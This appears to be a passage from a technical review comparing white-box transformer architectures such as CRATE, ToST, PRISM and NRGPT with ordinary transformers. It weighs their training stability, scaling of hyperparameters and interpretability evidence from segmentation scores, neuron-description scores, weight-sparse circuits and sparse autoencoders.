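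The search is still useful evidence that the settings transferred. If the best values had moved far outside the range tested, the loss would probably slope across that range, and about half of the sampled settings should have done better than the transferred ones. Instead, the transferred settings appear to be close to a local minimum at six times the width where they were tuned. The search cannot rule out a better combination further away. It also does not show how much the new rules helped, because Kuang and colleagues report no matching test of the original model with its old scaling.

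The main comparison used masked-word prediction with 15% of the words hidden. Every model trained for one pass through MiniPile, a dataset intended for data-efficient language models. The two baselines were BERT, which has separate weights in each layer, and the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Kuang and colleagues tuned both baselines at each model size but kept the Probabilistic Transformer's settings from its smallest version.

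Kuang and colleagues found that the Probabilistic Transformer had a lower loss than BERT at every size they compared, but a higher loss than the Universal Transformer. They compared models with the same number of parameters, and the Probabilistic Transformer reuses its weights, so it performs more calculations per parameter than BERT. They acknowledge that this explains part of its lead, so the lead does not show that it makes better use of computation. The model also trains significantly more slowly because it cannot use FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention in ordinary transformers.

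The Universal Transformer is the better comparison because it also shares weights across layers. Its lower loss suggests that the probabilistic design makes the model somewhat less accurate, although the Universal Transformer may have benefited from being tuned separately at each size. NRGPT likewise did worse than an ordinary recurrent GPT of equal size. Neither comparison shows that the derived model trains less stably. Kuang and colleagues publish the losses only as plots and do not report variation between runs, so the size and reliability of the gaps are uncertain.

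Some models that are not white-box also need an adapted version of μP. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derives new rules for networks that process data as combinations of waves, because these networks can grow in the number of waves as well as in width. By contrast, *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* proves that several mainstream image generators can use the same rules as an ordinary transformer. The Probabilistic Transformer needed its own derivation because softmax keeps its label activations near 1/N. Any network that repeatedly normalises a wide hidden state in this way would need a similar correction, whether or not its layers came from a probability model.

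## Do white-box models train less stably than ordinary transformers of the same size?

Testing Kuang and colleagues' claim requires counting how often white-box and ordinary transformers fail under the same conditions. No published study appears to have done this for any of the white-box families, although stability results are often in appendices, where they are easy to miss. In partial comparisons, white-box models usually predict somewhat worse than ordinary transformers of the same size. Training fails mainly in models that solve an inner problem for each input.

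### What would count as a fair test?

Both models should train on the same data. Size is harder to match because a network that reuses its weights does more arithmetic per parameter. A fair test therefore compares the models once at equal parameter counts and once at equal computation.

Each design should also get the same number of trial runs at every size, over a range of learning rates. Stability should be measured by the ratio between the learning rate at which a model diverges and the rate at which it does best. Raw rates are not comparable across designs, because a fixed multiplier inside a layer changes the effect of a given learning rate. For example, a model that does best at 0.001 and diverges at 0.002 has a twofold margin, which is smaller than the tenfold margin of a model that does best at 0.0001 and diverges at 0.001, even though the first model diverges at a higher rate.

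Finally, each setting needs several runs with different random seeds, which determine the initial weights. If none of five runs diverges, the true divergence rate could still be as high as 45%. Reliably telling a 10% rate from a 30% rate takes about 60 runs of each design.

The NRGPT experiments meet some of these conditions. They used matched sizes, repeated runs and a baseline that also reuses its weights. But Dehmamy and colleagues did not report how often training runs diverged.

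In one study from outside the four families, a layer with an explicit mathematical model trained more stably than attention, which counts against the general claim. *Stabilizing Transformer Training Through Consensus* (Venkatasubramanian, Moushegian and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with consensus, a mechanism formulated as a graphical model (a network of variables with explicit links between them). In tests on text, DNA and protein data, consensus trained stably over a wider range of learning rates than attention did. The paper also proposes a hybrid of the two that preserves performance, which suggests that consensus alone loses some.

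### How stable are ordinary transformers?

Ordinary transformers diverge too, and the placement of normalisation has a large effect on their stability. The first transformers used Post-LN (normalisation after each attention or MLP sublayer) and needed careful learning-rate schedules, while most later ones use Pre-LN (normalisation before each sublayer). A newer arrangement, Peri-LN, normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer. The open models OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 all use it, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

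Kan and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for 20,000 steps and counted the runs that diverged.

| Normalisation | Diverged with weight decay | Diverged without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Peri-LN | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| None | 5 of 5 | not reported |

The hyperparameters suited Pre-LN, so poor tuning does not explain its failures. However, each setting had only five runs. Across the two columns, Pre-LN failed in 4 of 10 runs and Peri-LN in none of 10. If both had the same true failure rate, a gap that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The result without normalisation is much clearer.

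Kan and colleagues explain the difference by following the gradient back through the network. Each layer multiplies it by the identity plus the layer's local sensitivity. Over 24 layers, a gradient that grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer becomes about 10 times larger, while a factor of 1.5 makes it about 17,000 times larger. Under Pre-LN, the sensitivity grows with the size of the layer's output, which nothing limits. Peri-LN rescales the output, which removes this dependence. Kan and colleagues also prove that token vectors grow at most in proportion to depth under Peri-LN, while their upper limit for Pre-LN with weight decay is exponential. Actual growth can be slower than the limit, as it was for the Pre-LN tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

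Multiplying every layer's update by 0.1 also helped. In a longer test, this lowered the final loss of a 124-million-parameter Pre-LN model from 5.43 to 3.13. The Pre-LN models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters reached 2.90 and 2.88 with full-sized updates, so training problems did not increase with model size in these runs. The benefit of smaller updates is also a small argument for unrolled optimisation, since a layer derived as a gradient step already contains a step size that a designer can reduce.

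Attention scores can also make training unstable. If training lengthens the queries and keys, the scores grow with the product of their lengths, and softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.79. Doubling the lengths of both queries and keys raises the first score to 8 and its weight to 0.999. Attention then hardly responds to small changes in the model's parameters, so it learns slowly or changes abruptly. To prevent this, developers commonly normalise the queries and keys or cap the scores. They also raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training and limit the size of each gradient.

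Researchers can also estimate the risk of instability before training begins. Each layer of a network multiplies certain patterns, called modes, by a roughly constant factor. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk from the share of modes whose factor is close to 1 in size. In its experiments, 66.7% of transformers trained at high learning rates without normalisation layers diverged, and adjusting the modes during training cut the rate to 12.5%. Applying the same diagnostic to CRATE, NRGPT and a matching GPT would take little compute and would be a first step towards a fair comparison.

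### What do the newer compression-based models add?

Four models that followed CRATE have separate derivations, and each comes with some evidence about training.

The Token Statistics Transformer (ToST) replaces attention with a calculation that never compares one token with another. *Token Statistics Transformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) starts from a coding rate in which each token belongs to each of several groups with some probability. The rate depends on the eigenvalues of a large matrix, which are slow to compute. Wu and colleagues prove that replacing the eigenvalues with the matrix's diagonal entries, in any set of perpendicular coordinates, gives an upper bound on the rate. The bound is exact when the coordinate axes are the matrix's eigenvectors.

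In a gradient step on this bound, the layer computes m, the average squared size of a group's tokens along each direction. It then shrinks the tokens along that direction by a fraction proportional to c/(1 + cm), where c depends on the permitted coding error. For example, if c is 1 and the step removes half of the computed fraction, the tokens shrink by 5% in a direction where m is 9 and by 40% in a direction where m is 0.25. The layer therefore preserves directions that the group uses heavily and suppresses the others.

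ToST's attention follows the objective more closely than CRATE's does. It subtracts its update, as a descent step should, and needs no truncated series. It uses softmax to compute the group probabilities, a use that a Gaussian model justifies. The match is still inexact because the gradient treats those probabilities as constants and training does not keep the coordinates perpendicular. When Wu and colleagues measured the bound on ImageNet images, it decreased in most layers.

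On OpenWebText, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 2.84. ToST reached 3.20 with 110 million parameters, 2.88 with 304 million and 2.72 with 655 million, so it needed more than twice GPT-2's parameters to come close to the same loss. On passages of 8,000 tokens, however, the smallest ToST took less than half as long as GPT-2 and used a quarter of the memory. On images, ToST trailed XCiT, the network whose attention it replaces, by 2.6 points at about 23 million parameters and 1.2 points at about 70 million.

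None of these results measures stability directly. But Wu and colleagues used GPT-2's hyperparameters for all three language models because they lacked the resources for a systematic search, and the loss still fell steadily as model size increased. A design highly sensitive to its settings would probably have trained poorly somewhere in that sixfold range of sizes.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) remove the MLP in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*. They assume that each token consists of a signal in one subspace plus noise in the others, and derive attention as a way to remove the noise. Under this assumption, they prove that each layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 + ητ, where η is the step size and τ is a threshold between ½ and 1.

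The theorem is less informative about attention than it seems, because its tokens exchange no information. It sets every attention weight below τ to zero, and because τ exceeds ½, each token keeps at most one weight. Under the theorem's assumptions, that is the token's weight on itself. Each layer leaves the noise unchanged and enlarges the signal, which grows about 86-fold over 12 layers for η = 0.5 and τ = 0.9. Kan and colleagues associate this kind of exponential growth with instability. Wang and colleagues suggest adding normalisation to improve performance, but it does not follow from their derivation.

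The experiments use plain softmax and compare two versions of attention, one with CRATE's shared matrices and one with the free matrices of an ordinary transformer.

| Model | Parameters | Loss on WikiText | Loss on LAMBADA | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared matrices | 102 million | 4.65 | 4.70 | 25% |
| Shared matrices | 182 million | 4.22 | 4.47 | 29% |
| Free matrices | 122 million | 4.19 | 4.42 | 38% |
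| GPT-2 | 124 million | 4.13 | 4.32 | 40% |

On these tests, the model with free matrices did better than a model with shared matrices and 50% more parameters. On a third text dataset, the Penn Treebank, the larger shared model did best of the four. Wang and colleagues plot training and validation losses that look smooth, but they report no divergence rates or learning-rate ranges, so the table shows how sharing affects accuracy but not how it affects stability.

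Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach an attention-only design in a different way in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*. They take the part of CRATE's objective that rewards tokens for spreading out and move it into the training loss, where LeJEPA, a method for training without labels, already has a term that pushes the network's outputs towards an even spread in all directions. They handle compression and sparsity with the alternating direction method of multipliers, which keeps two copies of the tokens and gradually makes them match. Attention updates the first copy, ReLU makes the second one sparse, and a third set of vectors accumulates the difference between them.

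The first copy becomes a weighted average of its old value, the attention output and a correction from the other two sets. This restores the shrinkage of the old tokens that CRATE's finished layer omits. Unlike an ordinary residual sum, a weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, which gives some reason to expect stable training. The experiments only partly test this. On small images, the model's training loss closely followed CRATE's over 800 epochs under identical settings. The largest version in those experiments, with 14.4 million parameters, reached 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.2% for a CRATE with 21.4 million. But CRATE is also a white-box model, so these results don't show how either model compares with an ordinary transformer.

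*PRISM* (Huang, 2026) makes the strongest claim that a derivation improves stability. The model pairs its attention heads, one for signal and one for noise, and raises the coding rate of the signal while lowering that of the noise. Each layer adds the signal head's output and subtracts λ times the noise head's. The two heads also encode word positions at different frequencies, with bases of 10,000π and 10,000/π, to keep them from learning the same patterns.

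Yu and colleagues derived attention with a plus sign by lowering a coding rate, whereas Huang derives it in PRISM by raising one. Huang's derivation agrees better with what Hu and colleagues measured in CRATE, where adding the attention output raised the rate. Huang does not report how the two rates change across PRISM's layers, so it is uncertain whether the trained network follows its objective.

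Huang trained PRISM with 124 million parameters on about 18 billion tokens of OpenWebText. The size of the gradient settled near 0.5 with no spikes, and Huang suggests that the white-box constraints smooth the training problem. But Huang reports no gradient curve for a matched baseline. GPT-2 appears only as a reference line at a loss of 2.85, compared with PRISM's 3.10. In the smaller experiment, on children's stories, PRISM beat GPT-2 but had 50 million parameters to GPT-2's 22 million.

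One smooth run shows that PRISM can train at this size, but many ordinary transformers of the same size also train without spikes. Huang raised λ gradually from 0.01 to 0.1 "to stabilize training" in the smaller experiment and reused those settings in the larger one. This schedule keeps the subtracted noise term small throughout training, so it could account for some of the smoothness.

### What has each family lost, and what repaired it?

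The next table combines these results with those for the other families. It lists the size of the largest model tested for each design.

| Family | Largest size | Type of cost | Repair | Does the repair follow from the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE and CRATE-α | 527 million | Capacity ceiling in CRATE | Wider dictionary, second dictionary, residual connection | Only the wider dictionary |
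| ToST | 655 million | Higher loss than GPT-2 at similar size | None tested | |
| Attention-only, from denoising | 182 million | Lower accuracy | Free attention matrices | No |
| Attention-only, with LeJEPA | 15 million | Slightly lower accuracy than CRATE in most tests | None tested | |
| PRISM | 124 million | Higher loss than GPT-2 | Gradual increase in λ, as a precaution | No |
| NRGPT | 128 million | Hyperparameter sensitivity, higher loss | Lower learning rate | No |
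| Energy-Based Transformer | 800 million | Training instability | Blocking gradients between steps, or adding randomness | No |
| DEQ | 98 million | Training instability, slow solver | Jacobian penalty | No, but the fixed-point equation is unchanged |
| Attractor Model | 770 million | Poor convergence without a good starting point | Ordinary transformer proposes the answer | No |
| Probabilistic Transformer | 400 million | Hyperparameter sensitivity | Scaling factors for width | Yes, for a modified free energy |

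The DEQ and the Energy-Based Transformer show clear training instability, and both have to differentiate the result of an inner calculation. The compression-based models take one or two fixed steps per layer, and their recorded drawback is lower accuracy. However, their developers seldom looked for instability, and loss tables don't include unreported failed runs.

### Which feature causes the trouble?

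White-box models differ from ordinary transformers in several ways besides transparency. Five features could explain the drawbacks in the table, and each explanation predicts a different experimental result.

If restricted weights cause instability, freeing them and changing nothing else should widen the range of usable learning rates. Nobody appears to have measured this at scale. Wang and colleagues compared shared and free matrices only for loss and accuracy, and in Hu and colleagues' small image models, every version of CRATE fitted the training data. A related experiment suggests that the kind of restriction matters. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes transformers with a fixed rotation imposed on their internal coordinates, and reports perplexity spikes and one late divergence with a dense random rotation, which mixes all the coordinates. A sparse rotation only swaps neighbouring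 coordinates and flips signs. It caused no such spikes because a network can cancel it by relabelling its coordinates, but a tied value matrix is harder to cancel.

If approximate solvers make training unstable, training should fail when the solver is given fewer evaluations, even if the layer stays the same. This has been observed in DEQs, where the same Post-LN model trained normally with 30 evaluations and diverged with 15. This is the best-supported of the five causes, but it applies only to models that have a solver, which CRATE, ToST and PRISM do not.

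Repeating an ordinary layer, with no energy and no solver, isolates the effect of reusing the same weights. The NRGPT study's recurrent GPT does this, and its final loss varied about seven times as much between runs as an ordinary GPT's. Some looped transformers, also not derived from an objective, failed until researchers added normalisation. Repetition can therefore cause training problems even in models that are not white-box. NRGPT's losses varied twice as much as the recurrent GPT's, which might reflect its energy, but that figure rests on three runs.

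Constants that depend on size, such as the Probabilistic Transformer's message weights, should cause problems only when someone reuses settings chosen for a different model size. A full search for new settings at each size would remove those problems but would not fix a flaw in the layer itself. Kuang and colleagues report no such search on the uncorrected model, so it remains unclear whether the layer is at fault.

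The remaining possibility is that ordinary transformers have had more engineering. Kan and colleagues removed some of that engineering, and all five of their GPT-2 runs without normalisation diverged. Much of the ordinary transformer's stability therefore comes from engineering added to it. The converse test would be to give a white-box model Peri-LN, normalised queries and keys, and as large a hyperparameter search as its baseline, to see whether the gap closes. No one seems to have run it. ToST instead used settings that people had chosen for GPT-2.

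Some of this engineering would mostly fit an energy-based derivation. Rescaling a layer's movement to a standard length, as Peri-LN roughly does, changes how far each token moves but not its direction, so a small enough step in a descent direction would still lower the energy. Near the minimum, however, a step of fixed length overshoots, and the tokens cannot settle.

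## How much interpretability survives scaling?

White-box transformers are somewhat less accurate than standard transformers, but their main attraction is that people might understand them better. Researchers have tested this for CRATE by checking whether an image model's attention outlines objects and whether a language model's neurons have meanings people can name. Both tests cover several model sizes, so they also give some idea of how interpretability changes as models grow.

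### What the objective leaves open

CRATE's objective rewards tokens that fit into a few subspaces, but it has no term for what those subspaces represent. If an image model could compress its patches equally well by grouping them by animal part or by brightness, the objective would have the same value for both groupings. The prediction loss determines which one the model learns during training, and nobody can tell from the derivation which it will be.

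The objective doesn't determine which axes a head uses within its subspace. If Q is a rotation, replacing the head's matrix Uₖ with UₖQ changes neither R^c nor the derived attention step, because UₖQ(UₖQ)ᵀ = UₖUₖᵀ. Each individual coordinate of a head therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

The sparse-coding block has preferred axes, so its individual entries are better candidates for readable features. But sparsity only requires an entry to be zero on most tokens, and the tokens where it is nonzero may have nothing in common that a person would recognise.

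Other families have the same gap. The Probabilistic Transformer gives each word a distribution over hidden labels, but someone has to look at the words that receive a label to work out what it means.

### Do CRATE's attention maps outline objects?

Vision transformers trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, often have attention maps that outline the main object in a photograph. Ordinary vision transformers trained to classify images generally lack this property. Yu, Chu and colleagues found in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* that CRATE develops this property from classification training alone.

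One of their measurements uses the attention map directly. Image transformers have an extra "class token", whose final vector determines the predicted category. The researchers took the patches that this token attends to most as the predicted region and compared it with the correct outlines in the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted region has 60 patches, the true one has 50 and they share 40, they cover 70 in total, so the IoU is 40/70, or about 57%.

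The other measurement, MaskCut, splits the patches into two groups by the similarity of their vectors, treats one group as an object, and repeats the process to find more objects. The researchers ran it on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and calculated average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted object counts as correct only if its IoU exceeds a threshold, and AP averages the results over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. The 57% match above would pass at two of the ten thresholds. Detection AP compares boxes drawn around the objects, and segmentation AP compares their exact shapes.

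The table combines these results with those of Yang and colleagues for CRATE-α. All models use 8-pixel patches.

| Model | Training | Attention-map IoU | Detection AP | Segmentation AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Small | Classification | 23.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| CRATE-Base | Classification | 23.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CRATE-α-Base | Classification | | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| CRATE-α-Large | Classification | | 2.0 | 1.4 |
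| ViT-Small | Classification | 14.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-Base | Classification | 19.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ViT-Small | DINO | 27.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| ViT-Base | DINO | 27.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The AP values are all very low, whereas detectors trained on COCO's labels commonly score above 50. A large gap is expected because these networks weren't trained to find objects, but an AP of 2 still means that the method misses or badly outlines nearly everything. CRATE separates objects from their backgrounds better than a ViT with the same training, but it doesn't do so reliably.

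Yang and colleagues conclude that scaling preserves CRATE's interpretability and may enhance it, because the scores rose from Base to Large. But the comparison covers only two sizes and includes no ViT-Large trained on classification. Such a model might have narrowed CRATE's lead. From Small to Base, the ordinary ViT's attention-map score rose by 5.1 points while CRATE's fell by 0.3, which cut CRATE's lead from 9.8 points to 4.4.

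The derivation led to one successful prediction. Each CRATE layer should group the tokens a little more tightly than the one before, so Yu and colleagues expected MaskCut to work better on deeper layers. Its score improved with depth in CRATE-Base, while in ViT-Base it was much lower and improved only slightly.

They also swapped individual blocks between CRATE and the ViT, using Small models with the same training.

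| Attention | Other block | Attention-map IoU |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE's, with shared matrices | Sparse coding | 23.9 |
| CRATE's, with shared matrices | MLP | 22.0 |
| Ordinary | Sparse coding | 18.4 |
| Ordinary | MLP | 14.1 |

Switching the ViT to CRATE's attention raises its score by 7.9 points, and switching it to the sparse-coding block raises it by 4.3. Most of the effect therefore comes from using one matrix for queries, keys and values. With a single matrix, two patches get a high attention score when their projections are similar, so patches from the same object tend to attend to one another. This could happen whether or not the layer lowers a coding rate. Yu and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton had already suggested making the three projections equal to help a network represent parts and wholes. The experiment is good evidence that the shared matrix helps, but weaker evidence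 for the objective that led CRATE's developers to it.

Yu and colleagues also looked for heads with recognisable roles. They chose four by eye from a model's response to one image, such as a photograph of a horse, and checked them on other images. The heads highlighted legs, bodies, faces and ears. Most people would hope to find features like these in a white box, but four hand-picked examples can't show how common they are.

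Segmentation scores, even perfect ones, only partly measure how well we understand a model. An outline of a horse does not show why the model answered "horse" instead of "zebra", or whether the grass behind the animal influenced the answer. ViTs trained with DINO also have the best scores in the table, so if segmentation measured transparency, these black-box networks would be more transparent than CRATE.

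### Can people name what a neuron does?

In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) trained CRATE language models with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers, along with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. They made CRATE's dictionary four times as wide as the tokens, as in CRATE-α, and treated each entry of the sparse code as a neuron. The largest CRATE has 81 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the largest GPT-2.

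The neuron scores come from an automatic method that OpenAI introduced in 2023. One language model receives text excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description, such as "numbers". Another receives only the description and some text, and estimates how active the neuron is at each token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and actual activations, multiplied by 100. If a neuron responds to both numbers and capitalised words, the description "numbers" will miss many of its activations and the score will be low.

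Bai and Ma used three versions of this score. The top-and-random version tests the description on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts, while the random-only version mainly tests whether the neuron stays inactive on unrelated text. The third version, from the AI company Anthropic, uses excerpts of 8 tokens instead of 64, which favours neurons that are rarely active. Each cell below gives CRATE's score, then GPT-2's, both averaged over layers.

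| Layers | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

The headline 103% improvement is the six-layer model's lead on the random-only score, but both scores are low in absolute terms. With a correlation of 0.06, the description predicts almost nothing about when a typical neuron is active.

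CRATE's lead also shrinks as the models grow. Between 3 and 12 layers, it falls from 5.5 points to 0.5 on the top-and-random score, from 7.1 to 2.5 on the random-only score, and from 2.0 to 0.2 on Anthropic's. The 6- and 12-layer models are six times as wide as the smaller ones, so the drop might be due to width as much as depth. At 12 layers, CRATE's scores still vary less from layer to layer than GPT-2's on all three measures.

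Part of CRATE's lead may come from the choice of scoring model. To save money, Bai and Ma used a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate the activations and checked some of the results with a 70-billion-parameter one. With the larger model, CRATE's lead on the top-and-random score fell from 3.4 points to 0.2 with two layers, and from 4.6 to 1.6 with three. Apparently, the smaller model was particularly bad at applying the descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. Bai and Ma nevertheless concluded that using the smaller model did not affect the comparison.

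CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. Its validation loss was 4.06 with one layer, 3.55 with two and 3.46 with three, compared with 3.83, 3.23 and 3.11 for GPT-2. Bai and Ma considered whether worse prediction might itself make neurons more readable. They found that a half-trained CRATE had lower readability scores than the fully trained model, which counts against a simple trade-off. Parameter count does not seem to explain CRATE's higher readability either, since the 12-layer CRATE scored higher on all three measures than a 6-layer GPT-2 with the same number of parameters. A more direct check would compare CRATE with a GPT-2 that has the same loss.

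Bai and Ma also tried steering the model by changing a neuron by hand and watching the output. In their examples, activating a neuron made words that fit its description more likely. CRATE computes directly with the sparse code, so changing an entry introduces no translation error. The examples show that steering can work, but not how often it does or what else it changes. They list editing through the network's mechanisms as future work.

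### Readable features without a derivation

Designers can also aim directly for readable features by limiting how many parts of the network are active or connected. Two recent designs do this without deriving their layers from an objective.

The ParityTransformer, from *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, places a bottleneck before every MLP. The bottleneck represents each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, rebuilds the vector from those features, and passes only the rebuilt vector to the MLP. The MLP therefore can't use information that this combination leaves out. Attention has no such bottleneck, so the guarantee covers only the MLP half of each block. In early experiments, adding a bottleneck before attention made the features harder to interpret.

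Storing a large dictionary for every layer takes too much memory, so the network computes each feature's direction from the feature's number. Every coordinate is either 1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the length of the vector. Each coordinate uses a chosen set of the number's binary digits, and is positive if that set contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that uses all three digits is positive and one that uses only the last digit is negative. The sets are chosen using the theory of error-correcting codes, which makes any two directions nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of at most 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.06 when d is 1,024.

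The network searches a hierarchy to find the active features without scoring the whole dictionary. It scores the features at the top level, keeps the best few, then scores only the features below those. The directions are fixed before training and have no meaning at that point. The design relies on the hypothesis that features will acquire readable meanings under any nearly perpendicular set of directions, as long as the network can use only a few at a time.

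This design also needed changes to train well. In early runs, up to 90% of the features stopped being used, until the developers standardised each feature's score. Rescaling the bottleneck's output to match the length of its input made training more stable.

The "interpretability tax" is mostly extra training, because the developers compared models with nearly equal loss. A ParityTransformer with about 200 million parameters needed 9.4 times as much text as an ordinary GPT to reach the same loss, and took about 1.5 times as long per token. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 6.7 and 1.2. Multiplying the two figures for each size gives roughly 14 times the training time for the smaller model and 8 times for the larger one. This ratio might keep falling as models grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

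Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took an approach that needs more compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few enough connections for people to trace.

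The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they held everything else at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

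The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that flags any opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which shows that the network depends on it.

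In another task, the model has to close a nested list with two brackets. It measures the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the same two brackets produce a weaker average as the text grows. From their understanding of this circuit, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long nested lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

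These are the most favourable examples. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match leading models.

Adding weights to sparse models while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the models more capable and their circuits smaller. But the researchers have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

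In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later tested whether the surviving weights can be interpreted individually. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speech". The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Rules that applied to more than half of the text did not count.

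The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
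| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the cleanest comparison, between the two story models, sparsity raises the strict pass rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. About nine in ten non-zero weights in the sparse model still have no short description that passes the strict test. Pythia's drop from 12.0% to 0.4% shows that a description can easily fit the text it came from but fail on other text. A rule that passes specifies when a weight matters, but a reader still has to work out what the weight does in those cases.

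### Could sparse autoencoders do the same job?

The main alternative is to train an ordinary transformer and analyse it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to represent each of a layer's vectors as a longer vector that is mostly zeros. A common version balances reconstruction error against sparsity, much as CRATE-α's sparse-coding block does. But the SAE's dictionary is trained to reconstruct a finished network's vectors, while CRATE's is trained to help the network predict.

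An SAE leaves the original model and its accuracy unchanged, but it must be trained separately for each layer. This took Bai and Ma between four hours and a day per layer on one graphics processor. Its reconstruction is also imperfect, so steering through it introduces errors.

Whether CRATE's neurons are more readable than SAE features depends on how Bai and Ma score them. In models with one to three layers, SAE features from GPT-2 scored higher than CRATE's neurons on Anthropic's short excerpts and generally lower on longer ones. Bai and Ma also trained SAEs on CRATE, which raised its score on the short excerpts by 34.8 points, compared with 38.1 for GPT-2. They read the smaller gain as a sign that CRATE's features were already better. But CRATE's neurons score only about 10 on this measure, so the SAE features were much more readable than CRATE's built-in sparse code. On the top-and-random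 score, the SAE lowered CRATE's result by 10.2 points and raised GPT-2's by 6.5.

The interpretability scores may be unreliable. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs get similar automatic description scores on transformers with random weights and on trained transformers. It also cites Korznikov and colleagues, whose random baselines matched trained SAEs at automatic description, detecting concepts and changing the model's outputs. These findings weaken the case for SAEs and are also a reason for caution about CRATE's neuron scores, which come from the same kind of automatic description.

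Interventions are a better test because they check whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour as expected. The ParityTransformer was tested by editing features to flip its answers on three standard tasks, including the choice between "he" and "she". It needed fewer edits than an ordinary transformer with an SAE on all three. The advantage was smallest on a task that relies mainly on attention, which the bottleneck does not cover. Steering also introduced concepts into the text more strongly (peak score about 0.23 against 0.18) and damaged fluency less.

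However, the ParityTransformer's features did worse than SAE features on automatic description. They did slightly better at detecting known concepts and showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on "snake" because a more specific feature activates instead. The features that were hardest to describe gave the most control, which suggests that how easily a feature can be described is partly separate from how well it can be used to control the model.

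### What does a derivation add?

The best argument for deriving a layer is that researchers can test whether it does what it was derived to do. If a layer should compress its tokens, they can measure whether it does, as Hu and colleagues did for CRATE's attention. An ordinary MLP has no stated purpose to test in this way. The derivation also suggests ways to change the design, such as CRATE-α's wider dictionary.

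The argument against this is that most questions about a model are about what it has learned, and such checks only cover the architecture. To explain why a model gave a wrong answer, someone has to find the features behind that answer. With CRATE, they still have to inspect heads by eye, describe neurons automatically or train an SAE, just as they would with GPT-2. Gao and colleagues predicted their model's failure on long lists by tracing its connections, without any objective for the layers.

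It is also hard to predict from the derivation which design changes will harm interpretability. When Yu and colleagues replaced CRATE's sparse-coding block with an MLP, the MaskCut score fell from 0.8 to 0.2. But CRATE-α's block is also close to an MLP, and its scores are slightly higher than CRATE's.

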